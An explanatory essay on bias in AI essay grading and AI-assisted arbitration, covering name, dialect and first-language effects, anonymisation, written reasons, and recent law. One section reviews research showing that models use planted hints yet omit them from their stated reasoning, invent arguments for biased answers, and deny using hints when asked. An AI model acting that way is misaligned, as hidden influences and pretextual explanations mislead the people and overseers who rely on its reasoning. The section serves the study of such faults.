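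The judges did ignore a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. They could also disregard what a search had found when deciding whether the police had been entitled to carry it out. Instructions therefore work for some facts, and judges may not know in advance which ones. The tape was highly relevant evidence, and such evidence is probably harder to ignore than a surname. Jurors have similar difficulty. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a meta-analysis that found that inadmissible evidence had a small but robust effect on verdicts, and that instructions to ignore it were less successful when they gave no reason.

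### How an AI system grades an essay

An operator can grade essays with a general language model by putting everything the model needs in the prompt. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o a scoring guide, called a *rubric*, and three example essays that human markers had scored 1, 3 and 6 out of 6. They asked it to work through the student's essay step by step and return a score with an explanation. The alternative is *fine-tuning*, which adjusts the model's internal numbers using essays that people have already marked. Either kind of system can also write feedback for the student.

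Zofia's identity can enter the grading at several points. The university's software might attach her name, disability record or earlier grades to the essay. An earlier grade could act as an anchor, like the lawyer's $10 million. If she wrote by hand, a program has to transcribe the essay first, and she may lose marks if it misreads her handwriting. Her first language may also show in her sentences.

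### Telling the model who wrote it

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports the largest experiment on stated authorship, though it used statements on contentious topics rather than student work. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten descriptions of the author, including "a person", "a person from China" and no description at all, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

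When no author was stated, average agreement between every pair of models was above 90%, although it was much lower on a few topics, such as Taiwan's sovereignty. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered all four models' agreement with them. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 points overall and 24 on international politics. It rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was from China. It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the Chinese government's position.

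The effect depended on the topic. DeepSeek agreed slightly *more* with statements about the war in Gaza when the author was described as Chinese. Agreeing with a text is also different from grading its quality, and a grader with a detailed rubric might do better. But the experiment shows that a label of a few words can change a model's evaluation of identical text, and that the change disappears without the label.

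There is less evidence from classrooms. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a test by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 changed its scores for the same writing when the description of the student's race, family income or school changed. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a GPT model scored a third-grade essay lower after one word in the prompt changed from "White" to "Black", but this is a single example and may only be noise. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that replacing "he" with "she" in essays systematically changed the feedback, with small to medium effects.

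Careful tests sometimes find no significant bias from names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Asking the models to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as the names did. The paper also cites Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues to the same group can shift a model's answers in different directions. An AI grader unaffected by the name Zofia may therefore still be affected by "Polish student" in her profile.

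### Marks and writing style

Anonymous marking removes the name and the profile but leaves the essay itself. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 questions in each of mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar mistakes, one with slang and one with phrases typical of non-native speakers, and tried to keep the content the same. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked all the versions out of 10, using a prompt that told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

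Both models penalised all three changes in essays:

| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama | Marks lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Only one of the 12 comparisons in mathematics and programming was significant. In mathematics, Qwen gave work with non-native phrasing 0.40 fewer marks. This fits the pattern in sentencing, where irrelevant facts seem to matter more when the adjudicator has more discretion.

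Slang can make an argument vaguer as well as less formal, so some of the lost marks may reflect a real difference in content. The researchers also didn't give human markers the same instruction and pairs of answers, and people might have failed to follow it too. Both models are now old. Even so, the instruction clearly didn't stop style from affecting these two models' marks.

To test whether a grader can tell who is writing, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by American school pupils and asked it, in separate sessions, to guess each writer's background and to score the essay. It would guess the writer's sex for only 8% of essays, but it guessed whether English was the writer's first language for almost all of them and was right about 82% of the time.

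That accuracy is lower than a program would have achieved by always guessing "native", since 90% of the writers were native speakers. The best evidence that the model could distinguish native from non-native writers comes from the one topic with many non-native writers, where it was right 86% of the time and always giving the same answer would have been right 75% of the time.

When GPT-4o had guessed a writer's language background correctly, its scoring errors were about 0.2 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones, on a six-point scale. When it had not guessed correctly, its errors were slightly smaller for non-native writers. Gender made little difference. Recognising a non-native writer may not have caused the larger errors, because the essays that were easiest to recognise may also have been the hardest to score. The error measure includes both overly generous and overly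 harsh marks.

### First language and the older scoring programs

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 27B on 480 essays and used it to mark 12,100 others from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Human markers at ETS, which runs the test, had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave higher marks to native speakers of European languages than to native speakers of East Asian languages. The gap was 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high, on a scale that runs to 5. The model rated 51% of the European-language speakers' low-band essays as medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian-language speakers'.

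These gaps may partly reflect real differences in quality. The high band covers marks from 4 to 5. If European writers in this band deserve 4.6 on average and East Asian writers 4.3, a perfect marker would also give them average scores 0.3 apart. Such a difference is plausible because 61% of the German speakers' essays but only 17% of the Japanese speakers' reached the high band, and a group that does better overall will probably also sit higher within each band. Gayed leaves open whether the gap reflects real quality, bias or both. The original marks, before ETS grouped them into bands, would help settle this.

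ETS faced this question long before language models. In 2012 its researchers Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali compared human marks with marks from e-rater, a scoring program that measured features such as grammar and vocabulary. The marks agreed closely for most groups, but e-rater gave writers from mainland China higher marks than people did, and African American writers lower ones. In the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, ETS used e-rater to check a human marker and called in another person when their marks differed too much.

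Chinese speakers therefore did relatively well under e-rater and relatively badly under Gayed's model, though the two studies used different comparisons.

### Dialect after the name is gone

The clearest evidence that a proxy can still affect judgments after blinding comes from a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in which models judged people by their dialect with no mention of race. The researchers adapted the *matched-guise* method from linguistics, in which people judge the same speaker using two varieties of a language. They gave models texts in African American English and standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked about the person who had written them. In a hypothetical trial where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted about 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of speakers of standard American English. The models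 also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described African Americans fairly positively when the researchers mentioned race, but dialect alone still brought out negative judgements. The contrast was sharpest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That training seems to have made the models more careful when someone mentions race, without removing their prejudice against the dialect.

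Later studies still find dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used tweets with the same intent in both varieties. The models linked the tweets to different stereotypes, more strongly when the two versions appeared together or the prompt named the dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested associations between dialect and character traits and found significant bias in 117 of 120 combinations. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, report a similar prejudice in judgements about housing and extend the finding to Nigerian varieties of English.

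The training process may be part of the cause. Developers often use a *reward model*, a program that scores a language model's answers to train it to give the kind people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English, and often gave higher scores to texts in the English associated with white Americans.

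None of these dialect experiments asked a model to mark an exam, and a model may recognise a writer's background without using it. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave nine models résumés without names or nationalities, in which every applicant listed the same language. The models identified the applicant's ethnic background about 76% of the time from details such as hobbies and community work. Yet their scores for job suitability differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo applicants. An operator therefore has to measure whether a writer's background affects the marks, as well as whether the model can identify it.

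### Deleting a fact or telling the model to ignore it

Suppose a model gives Zofia's essay 58 marks under her own name and 60 under an English one. An instruction to ignore names might reduce the gap to 1 mark or remove it, but the operator would need to check again after every change of model or prompt. If the operator deletes the name, the two files become identical, so the name cannot affect the mark.

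Deletion is therefore better for any fact that is stored in its own field and that the marker doesn't need. Instructions are less dependable, as Jadhav and colleagues found with essays and Karvonen and Marks found with job applications. If naming a dialect makes a model's prejudice worse, as Kondapally and colleagues found, a prompt that says "do not penalise African American English" might even do harm by drawing attention to the dialect. The operator should test such a prompt before relying on it.

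Style is different because an operator cannot remove it and leave the text of the essay intact. They could have another program rewrite every history essay in plain standard English before marking. But that program might repair a muddled argument along with the grammar, and the student would then get marks for reasoning they never wrote. A safer method is to have the program list the claims and evidence in each essay, with the passage that supports each one, and mark the list against the rubric. A tester can then check whether an essay and an informal version of it produce the same list.

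### When the marker needs to know

Zofia may be dyslexic, and the university may have agreed that examiners will not deduct marks for her spelling. An examiner who knows nothing about her will deduct them. The registry can attach the instruction "do not deduct for spelling" to her script, number 4471, without revealing the diagnosis. If she has also been ill, a separate panel can decide after the marking whether she needs a lower pass mark or another attempt.

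Blinding can also remove a reason for leniency. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research on hiring in which employers who could not see that a candidate belonged to a minority could no longer make allowances for a weakness in the application. Similarly, an examiner who knows that Polish is Zofia's first language may read an awkward sentence generously, while one who doesn't may think her careless. The rubric for a history exam should include a rule that awkward English loses no marks if the meaning is clear. In an English exam, the awkwardness is part of what the examiner is measuring, so it should lose the same marks whatever the writer's first language.

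Knowing the student helps most when writing feedback. A comment that Zofia has fixed last term's problem with sources is more useful than one written for a stranger. The system can settle the mark first and then receive her earlier work to write the feedback, in the same order as the prosecutors' two reviews. Software should lock the mark before the second stage and require a recorded reason for any later change.

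### Blinding for AI graders

Blinding transfers well from human marking to AI grading for names, profiles and earlier grades, and it is easier to do with software than with people. It is also more reliable than telling an AI grader to ignore what it has read. Ordinary software should remove these fields before the prompt reaches the model. If a language model has to redact names from the essay itself, the operator should check a sample by hand, because a single missed surname can identify the student.

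AI grading must use a different test of whether blinding has worked. Asking a colleague to guess the student's background isn't enough, because a model can use clues that people overlook. The operator should have the model grade pairs of essays that differ only in dialect or in signs of a first language, and check whether the difference in marks falls within an equivalence margin. A grader that ranks scripts side by side needs a separate test from one that marks them singly. The registry must also keep the students' background data where the grader can't access it, because nobody can check the results by group without that data.

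Anonymous marking does not prevent prejudice about the writing itself. This prejudice may do students little harm where the rubric rewards a correct answer in mathematics or code. Essays leave more to the marker's judgement, so a person should mark a random sample without seeing the AI system's score, and re-mark any script near a grade boundary. EU law already classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and removing names from scripts is weak evidence that such a system treats students alike.

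## Reasons and review in AI dispute resolution

Exam scripts can be anonymised, but courts rarely hide the parties' identities from the judge. Instead, they require the judge to give written reasons so that the losing party can challenge them before a higher court. Providers of AI dispute resolution offer similar safeguards, usually a reasoned award and a human arbitrator who signs it.

### How reasons and appeals work

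Suppose an arbitrator awards Marszałek £6,500 of the £8,000 he claimed. If she has to give reasons, she must justify the £1,500 deduction with a fact and a rule, perhaps that he left a leak at the chimney and that the customer may deduct the repair cost. She can hardly give his surname as the reason, and if she has no better one, she may notice this while writing and change the award. If she relies on a leak that none of the photographs show, he can point that out on appeal.

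In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court (2026) relied on both effects. It quoted an appeal judge's remark that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. It added that reasons reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions and help the parties decide what to do next.

Appeal courts in common-law countries usually decide questions of law afresh, but defer to the first judge on facts and matters of discretion. They ask whether the law permits the decision, and seldom whether someone else would have received a better one. If the evidence supports any deduction from nothing to £1,500, an arbitrator could deduct nothing from Marsh and £1,500 from Marszałek and give adequate reasons both times.

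Most arbitration awards can't be appealed on the merits. A Quebec court can set one aside only on listed grounds, such as a breach of the agreed procedure, and must let even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award stand. Review under US federal law is similarly narrow. David Horton, a law professor interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), notes that courts there generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. Written reasons in arbitration are therefore useful mainly for improving the award before the arbitrator issues it.

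### Whether giving reasons changes decisions

In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people evidence from a murder case, with the incriminating part either first or last. They gave more weight to whatever came first, the opposite of what the Polish study of evidence order found. The effect disappeared if Tetlock told them before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdicts, but not if he told them afterwards.

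In a 1999 review of the wider research, Tetlock and Jennifer Lerner found that having to justify a decision makes people more self-critical mainly when they know about the requirement in advance and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already committed themselves to a decision tend to look for arguments that support it.

Plausible reasons for treating like cases differently are often easy to find. In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man or a woman, described as either streetwise or well educated, for the job of police chief. Participants tended to treat whichever quality the man had as more important, so their reasons sounded like judgements of merit. The discrimination disappeared when they had to commit to their criteria before learning the candidate's sex.

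The evidence on judges is less direct. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment had to write reasons, and the defendant's character seemed to sway them even though they didn't mention it. In a 2021 version of that experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, the written reasons differed by country, but precedent had barely any detectable effect on decisions. The citations in a judgment may therefore reflect national writing habits more than what decided the case. Neither experiment compared judges who wrote reasons with judges who didn't, so writing reasons may still have reduced the effect of sympathy.

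Reasons also affect how fair a process seems. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave Americans vignettes about consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. In some comparisons, they rated an AI judge with these features as highly as a human judge without them. This supports intelligible awards only if the explanations are true, because a false explanation increases people's trust in the process without giving them a better reason for it.

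### What a model's reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. If a model's written reasoning were reliably faithful, Marszałek could search it for his surname to check whether his name affected the decision.

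Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks it's C".
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of its explanations mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2023. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong, and invented arguments for it. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the pattern. Those models are obsolete and were not trained to reason at length, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

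A team at Anthropic repeated this kind of test on reasoning models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. Further training on problems with checkable answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off while most explanations still omitted the hint.

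In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same fault without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The two experiments are compatible, because a model that very rarely contradicts itself can still leave every hint it uses out of its explanation.

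Other results from 2025 are more favourable to reading the chain of thought. The research organisation METR found that when models had to work out a complicated clue before using it, they almost always did so in the chain of thought. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to hide their reasoning on tasks that required several written steps. A calculation of interest on a late payment should therefore appear in the chain of thought. A surname, however, requires no working out, so it can influence a model's judgement of who is honest without appearing in the written reasoning. The chain of thought is therefore least informative about the kind of influence that matters here.

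Results from 2026 support this. William Walden found that reasoning models would deny having used a hint even when he asked them directly and had told them they were allowed to use it. Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that searches for biases a model's reasoning doesn't mention. It changes one feature of an application at a time, then checks whether decisions change and whether the model's reasoning cites that feature. In hiring, lending and university admissions, it found unmentioned effects of race, gender, English proficiency and formal writing. Marszałek's emails could reveal the last two. In the sentencing study that found an effect of sexual orientation, none of the explanations mentioned that effect.

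Stated reasons can acceptably omit some influences on a decision. An arbitrator who listed every influence on her thinking would write a very long award, and an unstated influence may be legitimate, as when a professor's opinion is decent evidence about an exam question. But a party's surname must not count, so omitting its influence can't be excused in the same way. Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile because it can reveal bias, as when a model writes "foreign contractors often exaggerate".

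### What a well-written award proves

A well-written award shows that acceptable reasoning can lead from the evidence to the result. If the citations are real and the sums are right, Marszałek also knows what he would have to disprove. But the award doesn't show that the adjudicator followed that reasoning, or would have followed it for Marsh. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found models producing sound analyses for opposite results in the same appeal, so a model can give good reasons whichever side wins.

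Suppose a contractor's name distorts 10% of awards. Reasons look sound in 98% of the undistorted awards and 95% of the distorted ones, because a fluent model can nearly always find something respectable to write. The chance that the name distorted an award with sound-looking reasons is then

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 9.7%.

Reading the award has reduced the suspicion from 10% to 9.7%. Poor reasons are more informative, since they would raise it to about 22%.

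Reasons are much better evidence when an investigator can compare them. Suppose the award deducts £1,500 because the photographs of the chimney are "inconclusive", and the investigator reruns the same file several times under Marsh's name. If the model now usually classes the photographs as convincing, the stated reason was a pretext, whether or not the system has anything like an intention to deceive.

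### The AI Arbitrator

The AI Arbitrator opened in November 2025 for two-party, documents-only construction disputes. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), examples labelled by experts helped to refine the system after it was trained on past awards.

Marszałek could correct the system's summary of his claims and evidence, and comment on its timeline and its account of both sides' positions. These checks can catch a misread invoice or a missing photograph, but only if he notices the error. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*, smaller companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40% of the association's commercial and construction cases.

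He would not see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award, the stages that matter most to the merits. An irrelevant-party effect could arise in the analysis even if both sides had approved every summary. For example, the summary might accurately report that Marszałek says he sealed the chimney, but the AI might still find him unconvincing in its analysis.

The American Arbitration Association advertises "100% human judgment" and insists that its AI system does not decide cases. Its technology chief, Diana Didia, has also said that the system reasons through the evidence and gives the arbitrator a draft to validate or adjust. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the amount of human judgement depends on how often and how carefully arbitrators depart from the draft.

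The published figures are mostly about speed and cost. The association reports that cases finish 20% to 25% sooner and cost at least 35% less. It also told Bloomberg Government that the system can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 25% to 60%. It hasn't explained why the two time estimates differ. Parties who choose the system may also have simpler disputes than those who don't.

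The American Arbitration Association's launch statement, question-and-answer page and current product page for its AI system don't give the number of cases decided, how often arbitrators changed the result in a draft, or the results of any test for bias. The association says that a governance committee oversees the system's outputs and that trained arbitrators check each one for fairness. It may well have run party-swap tests, but outsiders can't judge them without seeing the method and results.

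The association has since released a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator to show legal teams how an arbitrator might analyse a dispute before they file it. If its terms and settings allow, a lawyer could submit the same roof dispute under two names and compare the analyses. This would be a useful outside test of the underlying system, but not of the human review. The simulator might also give an advantage to companies that can afford to rehearse their statements many times.

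### Learning from inconsistent awards

Past awards are a natural source of training data for an AI arbitrator, but they contain the inconsistencies that the system should avoid. One side in the Quebec case called the award surprising because an arbitrator had decided the same issue differently in another dispute. A model trained on both awards could give either answer.

Suppose 60% of past arbitrators deducted the cost of fixing a leaking chimney from the contractor's price, and 40% rejected the contractor's whole claim. A model that reproduces these proportions will reach different outcomes in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of pairs of decisions on the same file. A model that always follows the majority will be consistent, but it will be wrong every time if the minority had the law right.

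Party effects behave differently from disagreements about the law. Training a model on the awards of many arbitrators averages out their individual biases but keeps any prejudice they share. Suppose one arbitrator awarded foreign contractors 10% too little, another treated them correctly and a third awarded them 10% too much. A model that learned the average of their awards would treat foreign contractors correctly, and so be fairer than two of the three arbitrators. But if the three had been 15% too low, 5% too low and 2% too high, the model would award foreign contractors 6% too little in every case.

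Courts have also corrected few of the legal errors in these awards, because they can't review the merits. Training data drawn from published judgments at least includes the appeal decisions that reversed some of them. The experts who labelled examples for the AI Arbitrator may have corrected many mistakes, but the association hasn't explained how they handled conflicting awards or whether they removed the parties' names.

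A training set of awards also leaves out disputes that settled. If contractors with little money tended to accept low offers, the data would include few of their strong claims, and the model might learn that such contractors usually lose.

### Whether reviewers correct the draft

An arbitrator who reads a biased draft can correct it, defer to it or correct it selectively. Researchers have found all three in human review of automated advice, though mostly outside arbitration.

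In a 2024 experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues, people judged whether defendants were guilty with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, especially if they saw it before forming their own view. Deference can also carry a party effect from an AI's recommendation into a person's decision. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates of different races. With no AI recommendations or neutral ones, participants chose each group about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time. None of the people in these experiments had an arbitrator's training, but Wu and Lin found that Shanghai prosecutors also struggled to depart from a recommended sentence once they had seen it.

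Judges do not always defer to risk scores. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, giving a judge a risk score had little overall effect on bail decisions. In Kentucky, judges often overrode the recommendations that came with the scores, and Alex Albright found that they overrode recommendations of leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. A human reviewer can therefore add an irrelevant-party effect as well as remove one. Arbitrators may defer more to a complete draft award than judges do to a risk score, since they can adopt the draft without writing anything, but this comparison still needs a direct test.

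To see how many errors a review would have to catch, suppose the drafts wrongly reject 4% of sound claims from contractors with English names and 10% of those from contractors with foreign names. Suppose also that the arbitrator never changes a correct draft to a wrong one.

| Share of wrong rejections the arbitrator corrects | English names: still rejected | Foreign names: still rejected | Gap |
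|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Half in both groups | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| 75% for English names, 50% for foreign names | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Five-sixths in both groups | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1 point |

To meet a one-point equivalence margin, the arbitrator would have to find five out of six wrongful rejections, each supported by fluent reasons. In the third row, the review halves the errors against foreign contractors, but they go from being two and a half times as likely as others to lose a sound claim to five times as likely.

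### The law at the end of 2026

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first American challenge to an arbitrator's alleged use of AI, a consumer claimed that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his case and had combined claims without consent. A federal court in California dismissed his petition in December 2025 because the case raised no question of federal law and the dispute fell below the $75,000 that federal courts require for a case between citizens of different states. The court did not decide whether delegating an award to a chatbot would be a ground for setting it aside.

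Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes a 2026 Quebec court ruling as apparently the first by a state court to set aside an AI-drafted award. A care provider had claimed back pay from a public health body. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice of disagreement was late. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, he cited some authorities supplied by the parties, but those he found himself either did not exist or belonged to unrelated cases.

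The court annulled the award and told the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. It reasoned that the parties had chosen a particular person to decide, so he could not hand over part of that task, and it concluded that he probably had. The invented authorities were central to his reasoning, so checking them might have changed his mind. The court did not treat the use of AI as a ground for annulment in itself. It also could not set the award aside for an error of law, and it thought the result on the deadline was compatible with earlier appeal rulings.

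Arbitrators in Quebec may still use AI for research, translation or editing, as they may use a clerk, if they remain responsible for the decision. Invented citations revealed this arbitrator's reliance on AI, but a better system would have cited real cases. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without such mistakes. Parties who choose an AI system have weaker grounds for complaint, because the court based its decision on what the parties had agreed. Arbitration Matters expects parties who choose AI to have very little room to challenge an award on this ground.

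California has gone further by enacting Senate Bill 574, which became law on 30 September 2026. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let them comment.

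The January draft was stricter in that it told arbitrators to avoid giving AI any task that could influence a decision, as Law360 reported. Legislators later dropped that sentence, along with one that made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* argued that an earlier version would have kept the AI Arbitrator out of California cases. The final text might still do so, because it keeps the ban on delegating "any part", with no exception for parties who consent. Analysing the issues and drafting the award look like parts of deciding a case, though the association can answer that its arbitrators make every decision themselves and merely start from a draft.

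The new section does not specify what happens to an award if an arbitrator breaks the rule, so a losing party would probably have to rely on existing grounds to set the award aside. Federal law may also limit the section. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban might conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements.

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system more than the arbitrator. It classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. It also classes as high-risk education systems that decide admissions, mark students' work, assess what level of education someone should receive or detect cheating in exams. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training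 data for bias, keep logs and enable human oversight, which includes warning the overseer about relying too heavily on the output. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but a program that drafts whole awards would probably not qualify.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date for both justice and education is 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards.

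### Reasons, appeal and sign-off for AI adjudicators

Written reasons let people check an AI adjudicator's facts, citations and arithmetic, as they do with a judge's. They are not evidence that the parties' identities made no difference. Judges' reasons are weak evidence of that too, but having to give them may at least make a judge think again. Requiring reasons barely changed the decisions of the models that Katz and Zamir tested. An operator can get some of the same benefit by fixing the criteria first, as Uhlmann and Cohen did. The system would decide each listed issue separately, using criteria set before it reads the file, and only then calculate the award.

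Appeal has to change more, because a second reader who sees only the award will miss most cases where an irrelevant fact about a party affected the outcome. A party should also be able to have the file rerun on the same version of the system with the names swapped. Consent to an AI system shouldn't remove this right. If the reruns disagree, a human who has not seen the draft should decide the claim afresh. This review would be broader than arbitration law now offers, but few cases would need it if the system is as consistent as its operator hopes.

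A human signature makes somebody responsible for the award and satisfies much of the present law. It proves little about neutrality unless the operator measures which errors reviewers catch. To do this, the operator can give arbitrators copies of closed files with deliberate errors in the drafts, some of them against contractors with foreign names, and publish the proportion corrected for each group. In live cases, arbitrators should record a provisional result before they see the system's analysis, as prosecutors do in race-blind charging. Both steps would reduce the promised savings. The operator should also keep every draft and let an independent auditor compare it with the final award, since the duty to keep deliberations secret may prevent the parties from seeing the drafts.
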